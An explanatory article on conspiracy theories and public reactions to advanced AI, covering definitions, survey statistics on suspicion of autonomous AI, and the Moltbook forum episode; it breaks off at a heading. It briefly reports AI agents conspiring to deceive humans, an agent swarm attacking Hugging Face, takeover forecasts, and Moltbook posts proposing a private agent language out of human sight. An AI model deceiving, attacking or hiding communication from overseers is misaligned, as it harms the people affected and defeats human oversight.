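# Public reactions and conspiracy theories about advanced AI, and whether they can be predicted

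## What counts as a conspiracy theory about AI

Conspiracy theories about artificial intelligence (AI) claim that a group of people or machines is secretly using the technology to do harm. Other public reactions to advanced AI include unease in opinion polls, protests against data centres and, at the extreme, violence. Earlier technologies drew similar conspiracy theories. RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023), a commentary by the behavioural scientist Douglas Yeung, cites the false claim that 5G mobile networks spread COVID-19, which led people in the United Kingdom to attack phone masts. Unlike the 5G theories, those about AI can sound like expert warnings, because some of the scientists who know AI best say publicly that machines may seize control.

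A conspiracy theory is a claim that a group secretly plots to cause harmful events and hides its role in them. *What Are Conspiracy Theories?* (Douglas and Sutton, 2023), a review of the psychological research, similarly defines one as a belief that two or more actors secretly worked together to bring about something that is of public interest but not publicly known. Douglas and Sutton derive five features from this definition. A conspiracy theory opposes the accepted account of events, describes malevolent or forbidden acts, and attributes events to people's intentions rather than impersonal forces. People share it for social purposes. It is also "epistemically risky", meaning that conspiracy theories as a group are more likely to be false than other beliefs, though any one of them may be true. Some researchers also include implausibility in the definition, but this assumes that conspiracy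 theories are implausible when that needs to be investigated.

A conspiracy belief is agreement with one particular conspiracy theory. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate a statement, often from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). A conspiracy mindset is a general readiness to explain events by secret plots. Psychologists measure it with statements that name no event, such as the claim that small unknown groups have more power over world politics than heads of state do. People who accept one conspiracy theory tend to accept others, but psychologists have not settled whether the mindset causes the particular beliefs or is just a name for holding many of them.

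In a takeover story, AI systems, or people using them, seize control of society. Takeover stories include conspiracy theories, forecasts and films.

Some of the events behind these stories are real. An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that pursues a goal over many steps by running code or operating other software with little human instruction. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) describes recent hacks in which AI agents conspired to deceive humans, and a July 2026 cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on another AI company, Hugging Face. AI tools have also helped to find security flaws in PHP and Java, two programming languages that run many websites and much business software. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the rush to patch the PHP flaws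 caused some outages. A visible AI action is anything an AI system does, or seems to do, that the public can see or read about. The definition includes apparent actions because an outage that people wrongly blame on AI can frighten them as much as one that AI caused.

### Three families of story

In human-control stories, people secretly use AI to control other people. The supposed plotters are usually governments and technology companies, which are easy targets, according to RAND's commentary, because much of the public already suspects them. For *Suspicious of AI?* (2025), Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues wrote ten survey statements about AI conspiracies, five of them about human plotters. In one, governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly and infringe their privacy. This statement doesn't mention secrecy, so someone who has read a city's published contract for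 face-recognition cameras could agree with it without believing in any plot.

In machine-plot stories, the AI itself conspires against humanity. One example from the same survey is the statement "AI intentionally collects human information in order to monitor and control humanity". These stories don't all fit Douglas and Sutton's definition, which requires at least two actors. A lone machine with a hidden goal would be a danger but not, strictly, a conspiracy. Several agents working together could be one, and the attack on Hugging Face makes that less far-fetched than it was when Zhao and colleagues ran their survey.

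In the first of Zhao and colleagues' studies, which had 300 participants, people who agreed with the statements about human plotters also tended to agree with the statements about AI plotters, even though human-control and machine-plot stories differ on who is in charge. The tendency was so strong that the researchers merged the two sets of statements into one score.

In hoax stories, the danger of AI is an invention that serves someone's profit or power. In the profit version, companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful, or to win rules that shut out smaller rivals. On 14 September 2026 US President Donald Trump wrote that AI taking over the world "is a HOAX" and that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", which he said pleased only China. His version conflicts with the profit version, because he also asked when the leaders of an industry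 had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. A claim can be a conspiracy theory even if a president makes it. Douglas and Sutton point out that elected leaders often spread such theories, so they define them by their conflict with the publicly accepted account rather than the official one. Scepticism about the risks of AI is not in itself a conspiracy theory. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has described those risks as overblown, and people can agree with him without believing that anybody is plotting.

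### Whether conspiracy theories are suspect as a class

Some conspiracies are real. Richard Nixon's aides covered up their part in the Watergate burglary, and tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. Philosophers therefore disagree about whether anyone may dismiss a claim simply because it is a conspiracy theory. Generalists think conspiracy theories are suspect as a class, while particularists think each one should be judged on its own evidence.

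Brian Keeley's article *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999) set the terms of the debate. Keeley found no feature that separates warranted theories from unwarranted ones in advance, but he argued that theories become harder to justify the longer they go unconfirmed. Defenders have to explain why no witness, journalist or court has exposed the plot, and they usually do so by adding those people to it. Eventually, believing the theory requires distrusting nearly every institution from which people learn anything, which leaves the believer with little to reason from.

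M. R. X. Dentith's *The Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* (2014) defends particularism. Dentith counts any explanation that cites a conspiracy as a conspiracy theory, including Watergate, and argues that habitually dismissing the whole class would protect real conspirators. Quassim Cassam's *Conspiracy Theories* (2019) disagrees. Cassam uses the capitalized term "Conspiracy Theories" for speculative, amateurish theories, which he argues work as political propaganda and are unlikely to be true. He accepts that Watergate happened but excludes it from this class. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which claims count as conspiracy theories, and the two positions are closer than they seem once that is settled.

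1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020), a short overview, argues that such theories are not inherently irrational or false, but that few explain events better than their rivals do. It also limits Keeley's argument, because only a theory whose plotters pervade public institutions requires such sweeping distrust. A claim that one AI company hid one accident requires only a handful of employees to stay silent, so it deserves a look. The poor record of conspiracy theories as a group is a fair reason to start with low odds, but the evidence for each claim still needs to be examined.

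### Telling a conspiracy theory from a reasoned concern

Three questions mostly determine whether a claim about AI counts as a conspiracy theory: whether it depends on a secret plot, whether an outsider can inspect the argument for it step by step, and what evidence its defenders would accept against it. A claim that needs a plot, offers no argument to inspect, and has defenders who accept no evidence against it is a conspiracy theory of the kind that Keeley and Cassam distrust. The answers don't determine whether a claim is true, because a reasoned concern can be mistaken and a wild guess about a plot can be right.

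Paul Christiano's warning of November 2026 describes an AI takeover but has none of these marks. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, and recently joined OpenAI's board. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as describing a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and in which anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. His account involves no hidden plot, since the developers are building the systems in the open and the trouble comes from competition and haste.

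Each step of the argument can also be disputed. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview held a few days later, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything) within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He thinks people would quite likely lose control of the systems at some point during such a rapid advance. He also thinks slowing down midway would have serious drawbacks, because the laboratories' security is too weak to keep the systems or the methods from leaking or being stolen. He said the risk of takeover within the year was more like 10 percent than 1 percent.

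A single year without an AI takeover would be only weak evidence against Christiano's estimate. If 10 percent is right, nine years in ten would pass without a takeover, and a sceptic who says 1 percent would also expect a year without one. It is easier to check the steps in his argument, which are whether AI progress keeps its pace, whether laboratories can protect their models, and whether developers can control the next generation. A critic who finds his odds far too high can still agree that these are the things to measure.

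The September 2026 lawsuit alleges a conspiracy in the legal sense, the term American antitrust law uses for agreements between competitors. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, reducing the value of what subscribers pay for. Most of their evidence is public, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies responded in agreement the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) adds that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement on slowing automated AI development, signed by senior employees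 of several laboratories. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

The plaintiffs allege coordination but very little secrecy, and a court can test their claim. The companies can answer that public agreement with an essay is not a pact, or that each made its own decision, and a judge can dismiss the case. The claim would become a conspiracy theory only if the plaintiffs lost and then said the judge was part of the scheme. Trump's "SICK conspiracy" claim, a response to the same calls for restraint two days after Amodei's essay, is much closer to a conspiracy theory because he gave no evidence of a plot and no sign of what would change his mind.

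The claim that the technology outages of November 2026 concealed an AI attack circulated in separate parts. *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages* (Matthews, 2026) notes that Laura Loomer, a prominent Trump supporter, provided no evidence when she wrote that leaders were lying and that this was "very clearly a coordinated cyber attack". *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Facebook video that contained the AI part. Its narrator listed an "AI takeover" among the calamities that somebody might have scheduled for 17 November, and cited only what "a lot of people" were saying, which gives readers no evidence to check. The day passed without the predicted calamity, and Wilkins expected true believers to move the date. The case illustrates Keeley's growing circle of liars, because Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration,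 JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) all gave separate technical causes, and a believer has to assume that all of them are lying.

People had reason to doubt the official account. *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, as offering only "98 percent certainty" that there had been no cyberattack. Hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system. There was also a link to AI, since the director of national intelligence said that the NSA's systems had failed to come back up after staff patched the PHP flaws, which AI had helped to find. That explanation names a cause that engineers can check, and it was fair to ask for more explanations like it.

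### Hearing, believing, fearing and acting

Reports on public reactions often don't distinguish between hearing a story, believing it, being afraid and acting. The Facebook video's more than 57,000 likes show that many people came across the story, but not that they believed it, were afraid or acted. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, warned against treating viral posts as evidence of a shift in public belief. "Your average conspiracy theory dies on the vine," he told Watford (2026) in *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*.

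People also vary in how strongly they believe conspiracy theories. Douglas and Sutton write that most survey participants range from dismissive to mildly sympathetic, while committed believers seem to form a separate cluster and often distrust the researchers too much to take part. People can also fear AI without believing a conspiracy theory, since anyone persuaded by Christiano has reason to be afraid.

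Action is the hardest of the four to trace back to a belief. Tangermann reports panic buying at Costco during the outages, but a shopper who stocks up on bottled water may believe in a plot, or may only expect other shoppers to empty the shelves. Belief doesn't push people in one direction either, since Douglas and Sutton link conspiracy beliefs to vandalism of 5G masts and also to a weaker intention to vote. Backlash, meaning organised or open opposition such as protests, blocked projects, votes or attacks, therefore needs its own evidence, separate from worry reported in a poll.

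### Reading the numbers

A correlation, written r, shows how closely two measurements rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. Its square is the share of variation the two have in common. In Zhao and colleagues' survey, conspiracy belief correlated at 0.32 with the view that AI can act without human instruction. The two therefore share only about 10 percent of their variation, and many people who think AI is very independent suspect no conspiracy. Statements about human plotters and statements about AI plotters correlated at 0.78, so they share 61 percent. Conspiracy belief and fear for society correlated at 0.63, which is strong for psychology but still leaves about 60 percent of the variation unshared. A correlation alone doesn't show which thing causes the other.

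Researchers often compare groups using a standardised difference, written d. This is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Conspiracy-belief scores in the same survey had a standard deviation of 1.35 points on the 7-point scale, so a d of 0.5 would mean a gap of about 0.7 points, and the groups would overlap heavily. If scores followed a bell curve, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ.

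Sampling error is the luck of who happens to be in a poll. When a share p of n people gives some answer, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 1,000 people split evenly that is 1.6 percentage points, and pollsters multiply by 1.96 to get the usual 95 percent margin, about 3.1 points. A comparison of two such polls carries the error of both:

1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.044

Two polls of 1,000 people each must differ by about 4.4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. A rise in worry from 40 to 43 percent could be chance, but a rise to 46 percent probably isn't. This threshold assumes a random sample and doesn't account for other sources of error, such as question wording. Douglas and Sutton suspect that some surveys overstated how many people held conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19 because researchers had written the answer options in a hurry.

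## Why people suspect AI systems that act on their own

People are more likely to suspect a plot behind an AI system when it seems to act without instructions and to serve someone other than its users. Zhao and colleagues tested this idea in one survey and three experiments, with 1,897 participants in total. Perceived autonomy is how far people think an AI system can act without human instruction. Shared interests, or "interdependence" in psychologists' terms, is how far people think the system serves its users' interests. A system can act on its own and still serve its users, as a burglar alarm does.

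People judge one another mainly on competence and warmth, and earlier research found that they judge AI in much the same way. A system seems competent if it works alone and warm if its goals match its users' goals.

Zhao and colleagues give two reasons why autonomy might look threatening. A more capable system could do more damage in the wrong hands, and a system with a fixed goal may sacrifice something people value to reach it, as when a self-driving car has to choose between hitting a bystander and endangering its passengers. Shared interests should make a system less threatening. For example, people worry less about a face-recognition system that uses their data only with their consent than about one whose owner sells the data.

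Van Prooijen's *An Existential Threat Model of Conspiracy Theories* argues that people turn to conspiracy theories particularly when distressing events leave them anxious or uncertain. They look for a cause, and a secret group with bad intentions is a simple one. Suppose a shopping app recommends a pram to a woman who has told only her sister that she is pregnant. She didn't ask for the recommendation, can't see how the app arrived at it, and knows the app makes money for somebody else. A company secretly listening through her phone would explain all of this. The app may only have inferred the pregnancy from her purchases, but that explanation is duller and no easier for her to check.

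*Why existential threats increase conspiracy beliefs* (2025) reports experiments on two habits of thought that could explain the link between threat and conspiracy belief. The habits are seeing intentions behind events that nobody intended and seeing patterns in coincidences. The experimenters gave 278 people threatening information about genetically modified food, and 296 others information about Japan's discharge of nuclear waste water. In both groups, the two habits statistically accounted for part of the link. The theory is harder to apply to AI agents because they do pursue goals, so someone who sees purpose in an agent's actions may be mistaken only about who is behind it.

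### The shopping app and the bank's chatbot

In the first experiment, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, a fictional AI that recommends products in a shopping app. Half read that it needed instructions from users, and half that it did not. Independently, half read that it worked to maximise its users' interests, and half that it worked to maximise the interests of the app's developers. Everyone then rated five conspiracy statements from 1 to 7, including one claiming that governments or corporations use ShopWise to collect personal information in order to control society.

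Conspiracy belief averaged 3.74 among people who read about the autonomous version and 2.83 among the rest. The standard deviations of the two groups were 1.58 and 1.50, which pool to about 1.54, so the standardised difference is:

d = (3.74 − 2.83) / 1.54 ≈ 0.59

This is a medium effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a random reader of the autonomous description would outscore a random reader of the other description about 66 percent of the time. A few sentences about an app made people less sure that there was no plot, but the average reader in both groups still leaned towards disagreeing that there was one, scoring below the scale's midpoint of 4.

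The second experiment was set in a bank, where a chatbot called ChatBanker gave customers financial advice. The third used a revised version of the shopping scenario in the United States and China. The d values below are calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Scenario | People | Belief: low / high autonomy | d | Belief: serves users / serves maker | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
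| Shopping app, US | 400 | 2.83 / 3.74 | 0.59 | 2.97 / 3.61 | 0.41 |
| Bank chatbot, US | 400 | 2.59 / 3.13 | 0.35 | 2.60 / 3.10 | 0.33 |
| Shopping app, US and China | 797 | 2.73 / 3.43 | 0.43 | 2.70 / 3.45 | 0.47 |

Autonomy probably had a smaller effect for the chatbot because its autonomy was described less strongly. The autonomous ChatBanker was described only as needing no information from the customer to personalise its answers, which raised perceived autonomy by just half a point, compared with 1.4 points for ShopWise. In the shopping experiment, people who read that ShopWise served its developers also rated it as more autonomous, so the experiment did not fully separate the two perceptions. In the bank scenario the two were separate and both still raised conspiracy belief, which is the best evidence that each has its own effect.

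The 300 people in the opening survey also rated AI's intelligence and transparency. Neither rating clearly correlated with conspiracy belief: the correlation was 0.09 for intelligence, which could easily be chance, and 0.00 for transparency. People who thought AI was intelligent also tended to think it was autonomous (r = 0.42), but when the analysis included both, only autonomy predicted suspicion. If that holds up, a model that gets better at answering questions should alarm people less than one that starts acting without being asked.

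These null results deserve less weight than the positive ones. A sample of 300 is too small to distinguish a correlation below about 0.11 from zero, and none of the experiments varied intelligence or transparency. The transparency questions were about AI in general, such as whether lay people can easily understand its decisions, so the answers don't show whether a company's disclosures would reduce suspicion.

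### Whether fear is the missing link

Zhao and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether a sense of threat helps connect perceived autonomy to conspiracy belief. The method estimates how much of one factor's effect on another passes through a third. In the survey, perceived threat to society partly accounted for the links from both autonomy and shared interests to conspiracy belief, while threat to oneself and powerlessness did not. People who suspected a plot seem to have worried more about what AI would do to society than about what it would do to them personally.

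The experiments were less tidy. For the shopping app, threat to society carried the effect of autonomy but not that of shared interests. For the bank chatbot it was exactly the other way round, and in the two-country experiment threat carried both. The researchers suggest that the setting may have made the difference, but they call this speculative. When they pooled all their samples, both routes were statistically significant. (The printed results of that pooled analysis seem to have the two labels swapped, since as they stand autonomy makes people feel less threatened, against every separate study.)

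Even a consistent result would not show whether fear comes before conspiracy beliefs or after them. Participants answered the questions about threat and about conspiracies in the same sitting, and someone who already believes that corporations use an app to control society has good reason to feel threatened by it. To show that fear comes first, researchers would have to change the fear directly while keeping the description of the AI the same.

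In *Do stress, depression, and anxiety lead to beliefs in conspiracy theories?*, Fox, Williams and Hill (2025) surveyed 970 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom monthly for seven months. They preregistered 15 hypotheses about how distress and conspiracy belief affect each other, and the data supported one, a small effect of anxiety on belief. They concluded that there is reason to doubt that distress or "existential threat" often motivates conspiracy beliefs.

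This is a serious problem for the emotional version of the theory, in which anxious people believe in plots to make sense of their feelings. It is less of a problem for a version in which people believe in plots because they see a threat, whether or not they feel distressed. Fox and colleagues measured general distress, whereas Zhao and colleagues asked about worries that AI in particular would harm society, which a calm person can have. Zhao's later work on natural disasters also fits this second version. According to VU Amsterdam's *A sense of threat fuels belief in conspiracy theories* (2026), people in places with a higher risk of disasters are more likely to believe conspiracy theories, but confidence that the government can cope weakens the connection.

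### American and Chinese participants

The effect of autonomy on suspicion did not differ reliably between the United States and China. Zhao and colleagues had expected it to be stronger in the United States, because earlier research had found Americans more worried about AI and privacy. Unexpectedly, the countries differed in the effect of shared interests. Whether the app served its users or its developers explained about 14 percent of the variation in conspiracy belief among Chinese participants and only about 1 percent among Americans.

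Part of that gap may exist because many Americans did not believe that a shopping app would put its users first. The same description explained 65 percent of the variation in perceived shared interests in China but 33 percent in the United States.

American participants also held stronger conspiracy beliefs overall, and the researchers' statistical analysis linked this to greater concern about privacy. It is hard to tell whether this reflects a difference between the two countries, because the samples also differed in education. About 92 percent of the Chinese participants had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 57 percent of the Americans, and the analysis adjusted for age and gender but not education. Some Chinese participants may also have answered cautiously when asked about governments controlling society.

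### Suspicion of the maker

People may distrust an AI system's owner more than the system itself. *Deeper Down the Rabbit Hole* (Trang, Kraemer and colleagues, 2025) studies "technology conspiracy beliefs", which hold that an organisation secretly uses the technology it issues for evil ends. In the paper's model, these beliefs depend partly on whether the technology seems useful, easy to use and risky, and partly on whether the issuer, meaning the company or government behind it, seems powerful and malevolent.

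*Deeper Down the Rabbit Hole* surveyed 1,007 Americans in December 2022 to see how many believed ten theories taken from a conspiracy forum. The figures come from the paper's appendix, and "agreed" includes people who strongly agreed.

| Claim | Had heard it | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon secretly listens through Echo speakers to manipulate people | 67% | 36% |
| Facebook Messenger gives the FBI private messages with no legal obligation | 39% | 33% |
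| Google skews its search results to help the political left | 50% | 25% |
| Drug companies doctor Wikipedia to hide the harm treatments do | 15% | 22% |
| Windows has hidden backdoors for US government agencies | 25% | 21% |
| Hidden powers rigged recent US elections through voting machines | 82% | 19% |
| COVID-19 tracing apps have backdoors for government agencies | 32% | 16% |
| The US tax agency uses tax software to defraud taxpayers | 11% | 9% |
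| China's government is behind Bitcoin and uses it to manipulate the world economy | 18% | 7% |
| Powerful groups read and control minds through iPhones | 17% | 3% |

Many people can know a theory without believing it, as the voting-machine theory shows. In the Wikipedia row, more people agreed with the claim than had ever heard it, so at least 7 percent of the sample must have first met the theory in the questionnaire and agreed with it. A survey like this therefore measures both what people already believe and what they find plausible when a researcher suggests it. Agreement was highest for theories about companies or agencies getting access to private data and lowest for mind control. None of the ten theories involves an AI system acting on its own, so the survey doesn't measure how many people believe AI takeover stories.

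The second study concerned the Corona-Warn-App, which the German government issued to trace COVID-19 contacts. The researchers questioned people in three rounds, and the final sample included 308 of the original 565. A conspiracy mindset in an earlier round best predicted suspicion of the app, with a standardised coefficient of 0.56. A person one standard deviation higher on mindset scored about 0.56 standard deviations higher on suspicion, other things equal. Perceived privacy risk came next at 0.20. People who found the app easy to use suspected it slightly less (−0.10), and its perceived usefulness made no reliable difference.

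An experiment with 363 people then varied the description of a technology's maker. Participants read an article about DiCa, a fictional device that adds digital features to almost any car. In one version, college graduates had founded the company with their own money and crowdfunding, struggled with the safety regulator, and failed to get a hearing from lawmakers. In the other, Silicon Valley executives and venture capitalists had founded it, won immediate approval through political influence, and shaped legislation. The article also varied whether consumer groups praised the company or criticised it for answering customers badly and reporting faults slowly.

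Describing the company as malevolent or powerful raised suspicion, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.18 respectively. Even a mild description of malevolence, mostly about poor customer service, was enough. Perceived risk also raised suspicion more when the company was powerful. Usefulness, which had made no difference to suspicion of the German app, predicted less suspicion here (−0.41), but the link was weaker when the company seemed malevolent or powerful.

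These results fit well with those of Zhao and colleagues. In one set of experiments, people seem to consider whether anyone can stop the software and whether it is on their side. In the other, they seem to consider the same things about the company. Neither team varied both the software and the company in the same experiment, so nobody knows whether people would accept a more autonomous product from a company they trust.

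### Whether one belief leads to others

Trang and colleagues also argue that suspicion of a technology can strengthen a wider conspiracy mindset, which then produces more suspicion of technologies. In the German study, people who suspected the app more in one round had a stronger conspiracy mindset in the next, with a coefficient of 0.45 after allowing for their earlier mindset. The coefficient in the car study was 0.20. The University of Göttingen's press release *Deeper down the rabbit hole* (2024) describes a "vicious cycle" and quotes Manuel Trenz, one of the researchers, on the "devastating consequences" of such beliefs.

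They also ran two experiments, one for each direction of the cycle. In the first, with 637 people, one group recalled times when they had sensed a secret plot, and the other recalled things they had found interesting. The plot group then suspected DiCa more, averaging 3.64 on a 7-point scale compared with 3.18 for the other group (d ≈ 0.30). In the second, with 659 people, one group read an expert's warning about hidden functions in the device and its maker's ties to senior officials. Their suspicion of DiCa was 1.2 points higher than the control group's, but their general conspiracy mindset was only 0.34 points higher (d ≈ 0.21).

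So a belief about one technology can shift the mindset slightly, at least for a few minutes. But the second experiment is weaker support for this than it looks. An apparently independent expert had just told participants that a company with friends in government was hiding something. They then answered mindset questions about whether a few powerful groups determine the destiny of millions, so some change in their answers was likely.

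Earlier evidence for a cycle came from the pandemic. Researchers questioned roughly 500 Americans in June 2020 and again six months later, according to Live Science's *Belief that COVID-19 was a hoax is a gateway drug to other conspiracy theories*. People who had believed COVID-19 conspiracy theories were later more likely to believe that there was widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Medical Xpress' *COVID-19 conspiracy theories could be a 'gateway' to belief in more conspiracies* (2022) adds that the link held after the researchers adjusted for people's initial tendency to believe such theories.

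In studies with only two or three rounds, lasting differences between people can look like one belief causing another, because no questionnaire captures those differences perfectly. Someone who deeply distrusts institutions, for example, will tend to score high on every measure in every round. Trang and colleagues ran an extra analysis to separate these lasting differences from changes within each person. The effect held up, but they had only two measurements per person.

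In *Does developing a belief in one conspiracy theory lead a person to…*, Williams, Marques and colleagues (2025) surveyed 498 people monthly for seven months in one study and another 978 for thirteen months in a second. They compared each person with that person's own average and found that people who believed one theory more than usual one month believed other theories very slightly more than usual the next. Dolan (2025), in *New research supports the “rabbit hole” model of conspiratorial thinking*, puts the typical effect at a few hundredths of a point on a 5-point scale. Williams told Dolan that if people do fall down a rabbit hole, it has "a rather gradual slope". In the first study, the average of the 90 links between pairs of theories was significant, but no individual link was after correction for the number of tests.

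Williams and colleagues tested links between particular theories, whereas Trang and colleagues tested the effect on a general mindset, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Williams also concedes that outside events could have changed several beliefs at once. Still, Williams's design is stronger for this question, and the "vicious cycle" appears weak even on Trang's figures. In the car study, the estimated effect of belief on mindset was 0.20, and that of mindset on belief was 0.23. If both effects are causal, an initial increase in belief leads to a further increase less than 5 percent as large (0.20 × 0.23) after one cycle. Suspicion of one AI product probably makes people slightly more likely to suspect others, but it is unlikely to turn many of them into conspiracy theorists.

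Conspiracy theories may increase suspicion of AI by encouraging people to treat it as a person. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories and Societal Challenges* (2026), found that people used more personal pronouns with an AI after reading conspiracy theories. VU Amsterdam reports that people who believe conspiracy theories more strongly are also more likely to attribute feelings, intentions or conscious motives to AI systems. Someone who thinks a chatbot has motives can more easily come to believe that it is plotting.

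### What the questionnaires measure

All of this depends on which statements researchers count as conspiracy theories, and some of those choices are doubtful. Companies do collect personal data on a vast scale, so the monitoring statement in the survey by Zhao and colleagues is partly true. The Echo statement claims that Amazon listens, that it listens even when the device is inactive, and that it aims to manipulate the population. A respondent who accepts only the first claim has to decide whether that counts as agreeing.

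The problem is worse in the most detailed questionnaire on the subject, the AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale. Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues developed it in *Dark Future* (2025) with 788 people in Turkey, recruited through internet forums and social media. Their average age was 25, and just over half were undergraduates. The researchers kept 30 of their original 49 statements, in five groups: global control, disinformation, human labour and intelligence, arms rivalry, and personal relationships. People rate each statement from 1 to 5.

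The scale meets the usual technical standards. The answers are consistent with one another, and the five groups found in one half of the sample also fitted the other half. But consistent answers show only that the statements measure something in common, which may not be conspiracy belief.

One statement in the original pool, "AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans", is a forecast with no plotters or secret. Christiano, who argues openly that takeover is a serious risk, could agree with much of it. Another statement originally claimed that a handful of people would stand behind an AI-controlled world order and direct humanity in their own interests. On the advice of language and measurement experts, the researchers shortened it and cut the part about interests, which was the closest it came to describing a malicious purpose. Their introduction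 likewise lists fears about lost jobs, dangerous weapons and human extinction as concerns that "have turned into conspiracy theories".

People with no theory of a plot volunteer much the same fears. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) asked 330 people, representative of the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics, what they feared about AI. Job losses came up 144 times, misinformation 55 times, AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times, global conflict 17 times and reduced social connection 11 times. Each of the five parts of the Turkish scale corresponds to one of these fears. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) also asks people how far they agree with concerns about humans losing control to AI, but treats their answers as opinions on an ordinary subject of public debate, whereas the Turkish scale could count the same person as a conspiracy believer.

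The Turkish results suggest that the scale picks up a lot of ordinary worry. Scores correlated at 0.65 with anxiety about AI replacing jobs but at only 0.51 with belief in general conspiracy theories, such as a cover-up of alien contact. The average score was about 3.7 out of 5, well above the midpoint. Scores were highest for relationships and arms rivalry and lowest for global control, the part closest to a takeover story. People with graduate education scored higher than those who had stopped at high school (3.75 against 3.51), whereas van Prooijen's earlier research found that education goes with weaker conspiracy belief. It seems more likely that educated people had sensible reasons to agree with the statements than that AI reverses the usual pattern. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is not representative and that the scale needs testing in other cultures, but they do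 not acknowledge that it may count reasoned concern as conspiracy belief.

Researchers have met this difficulty outside AI too. *Measuring Belief in Conspiracy Theories Across Borders* criticises existing scales of specific beliefs for weak validation and "content contamination", meaning that they pick up things other than conspiracy belief. In *The Conspiracy Mentality Scale*, Stojanov and Halberstadt found that answers to their questions split into two factors, one of which was rational scepticism. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* describes a study that sorted invented conspiracy theories into plausible and implausible ones. The plausible group included a theory about a shadowy organisation using AI to sway elections. A better AI questionnaire would have separate questions about whether people expect a harm, whether they think somebody intends it, and whether they think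 that person is hiding it.

This flaw most weakens claims about how many people hold conspiracy beliefs about AI, because an average score of 3.7 means little if half of it reflects worry about jobs. It affects the experiments less, since both groups rated the same statements and only the description of the AI differed. But the descriptions weren't neutral either. Zhao and colleagues note that they presented the threat of autonomy in terms of privacy, and half of their participants read that the app put its developers' interests first. That gave those participants a reason to think misuse of their data was more likely, so part of the rise in their scores may be a reasonable response.

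## How a story of machines plotting takes shape

A takeover story often begins with machine output that could mean several things. Someone reads an intention into it, and a screenshot shows it without the people and instructions that produced it. The output resembles a familiar film plot, a famous person comments on it, and a newspaper puts it in a headline. Stories can skip some of these steps, but the one about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went through all of them in five days.

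### The alarm over Moltbook

Moltbook works like the online forum Reddit, except that AI agents write the posts and humans are only supposed to watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model manage its owner's files and messages. An owner typically gives the agent a simple personality and tells it to join Moltbook. The agent then returns every few hours to read and post.

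The agents were soon posting about their own consciousness, a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and the obsolescence of humanity. Posts about secrecy caused particular alarm. *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026) describes one that proposed a language only agents could understand and another suggesting that bots "need private spaces". The New York Post ran the headline "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall".

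Elon Musk wrote that Moltbook marked "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Karpathy later called it a "dumpster fire", and that people online were comparing it to Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

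People read intentions into far simpler programs. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chat program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' words into questions. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) describes how astonished Weizenbaum was when people credited it with empathy and a personality. Readers of a Moltbook post about wanting privacy have less to imagine than ELIZA's users did, because the intention is already written in the post.

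Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Moltbook* suggests telling real intentions from performance by looking for causes and effects outside the forum. For example, one could check whether an agent that complains about a tedious project is really working on one, or whether an agent whose religion forbids using software tools on the Sabbath stops doing its owner's work that day. One agent thanked another for a tip, saying it "used to spend weeks" debating how to design software, which no agent of the time could have done. By this test, a post announcing a plot is weak evidence of one until some agent acts on it.

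### Who was behind the posts

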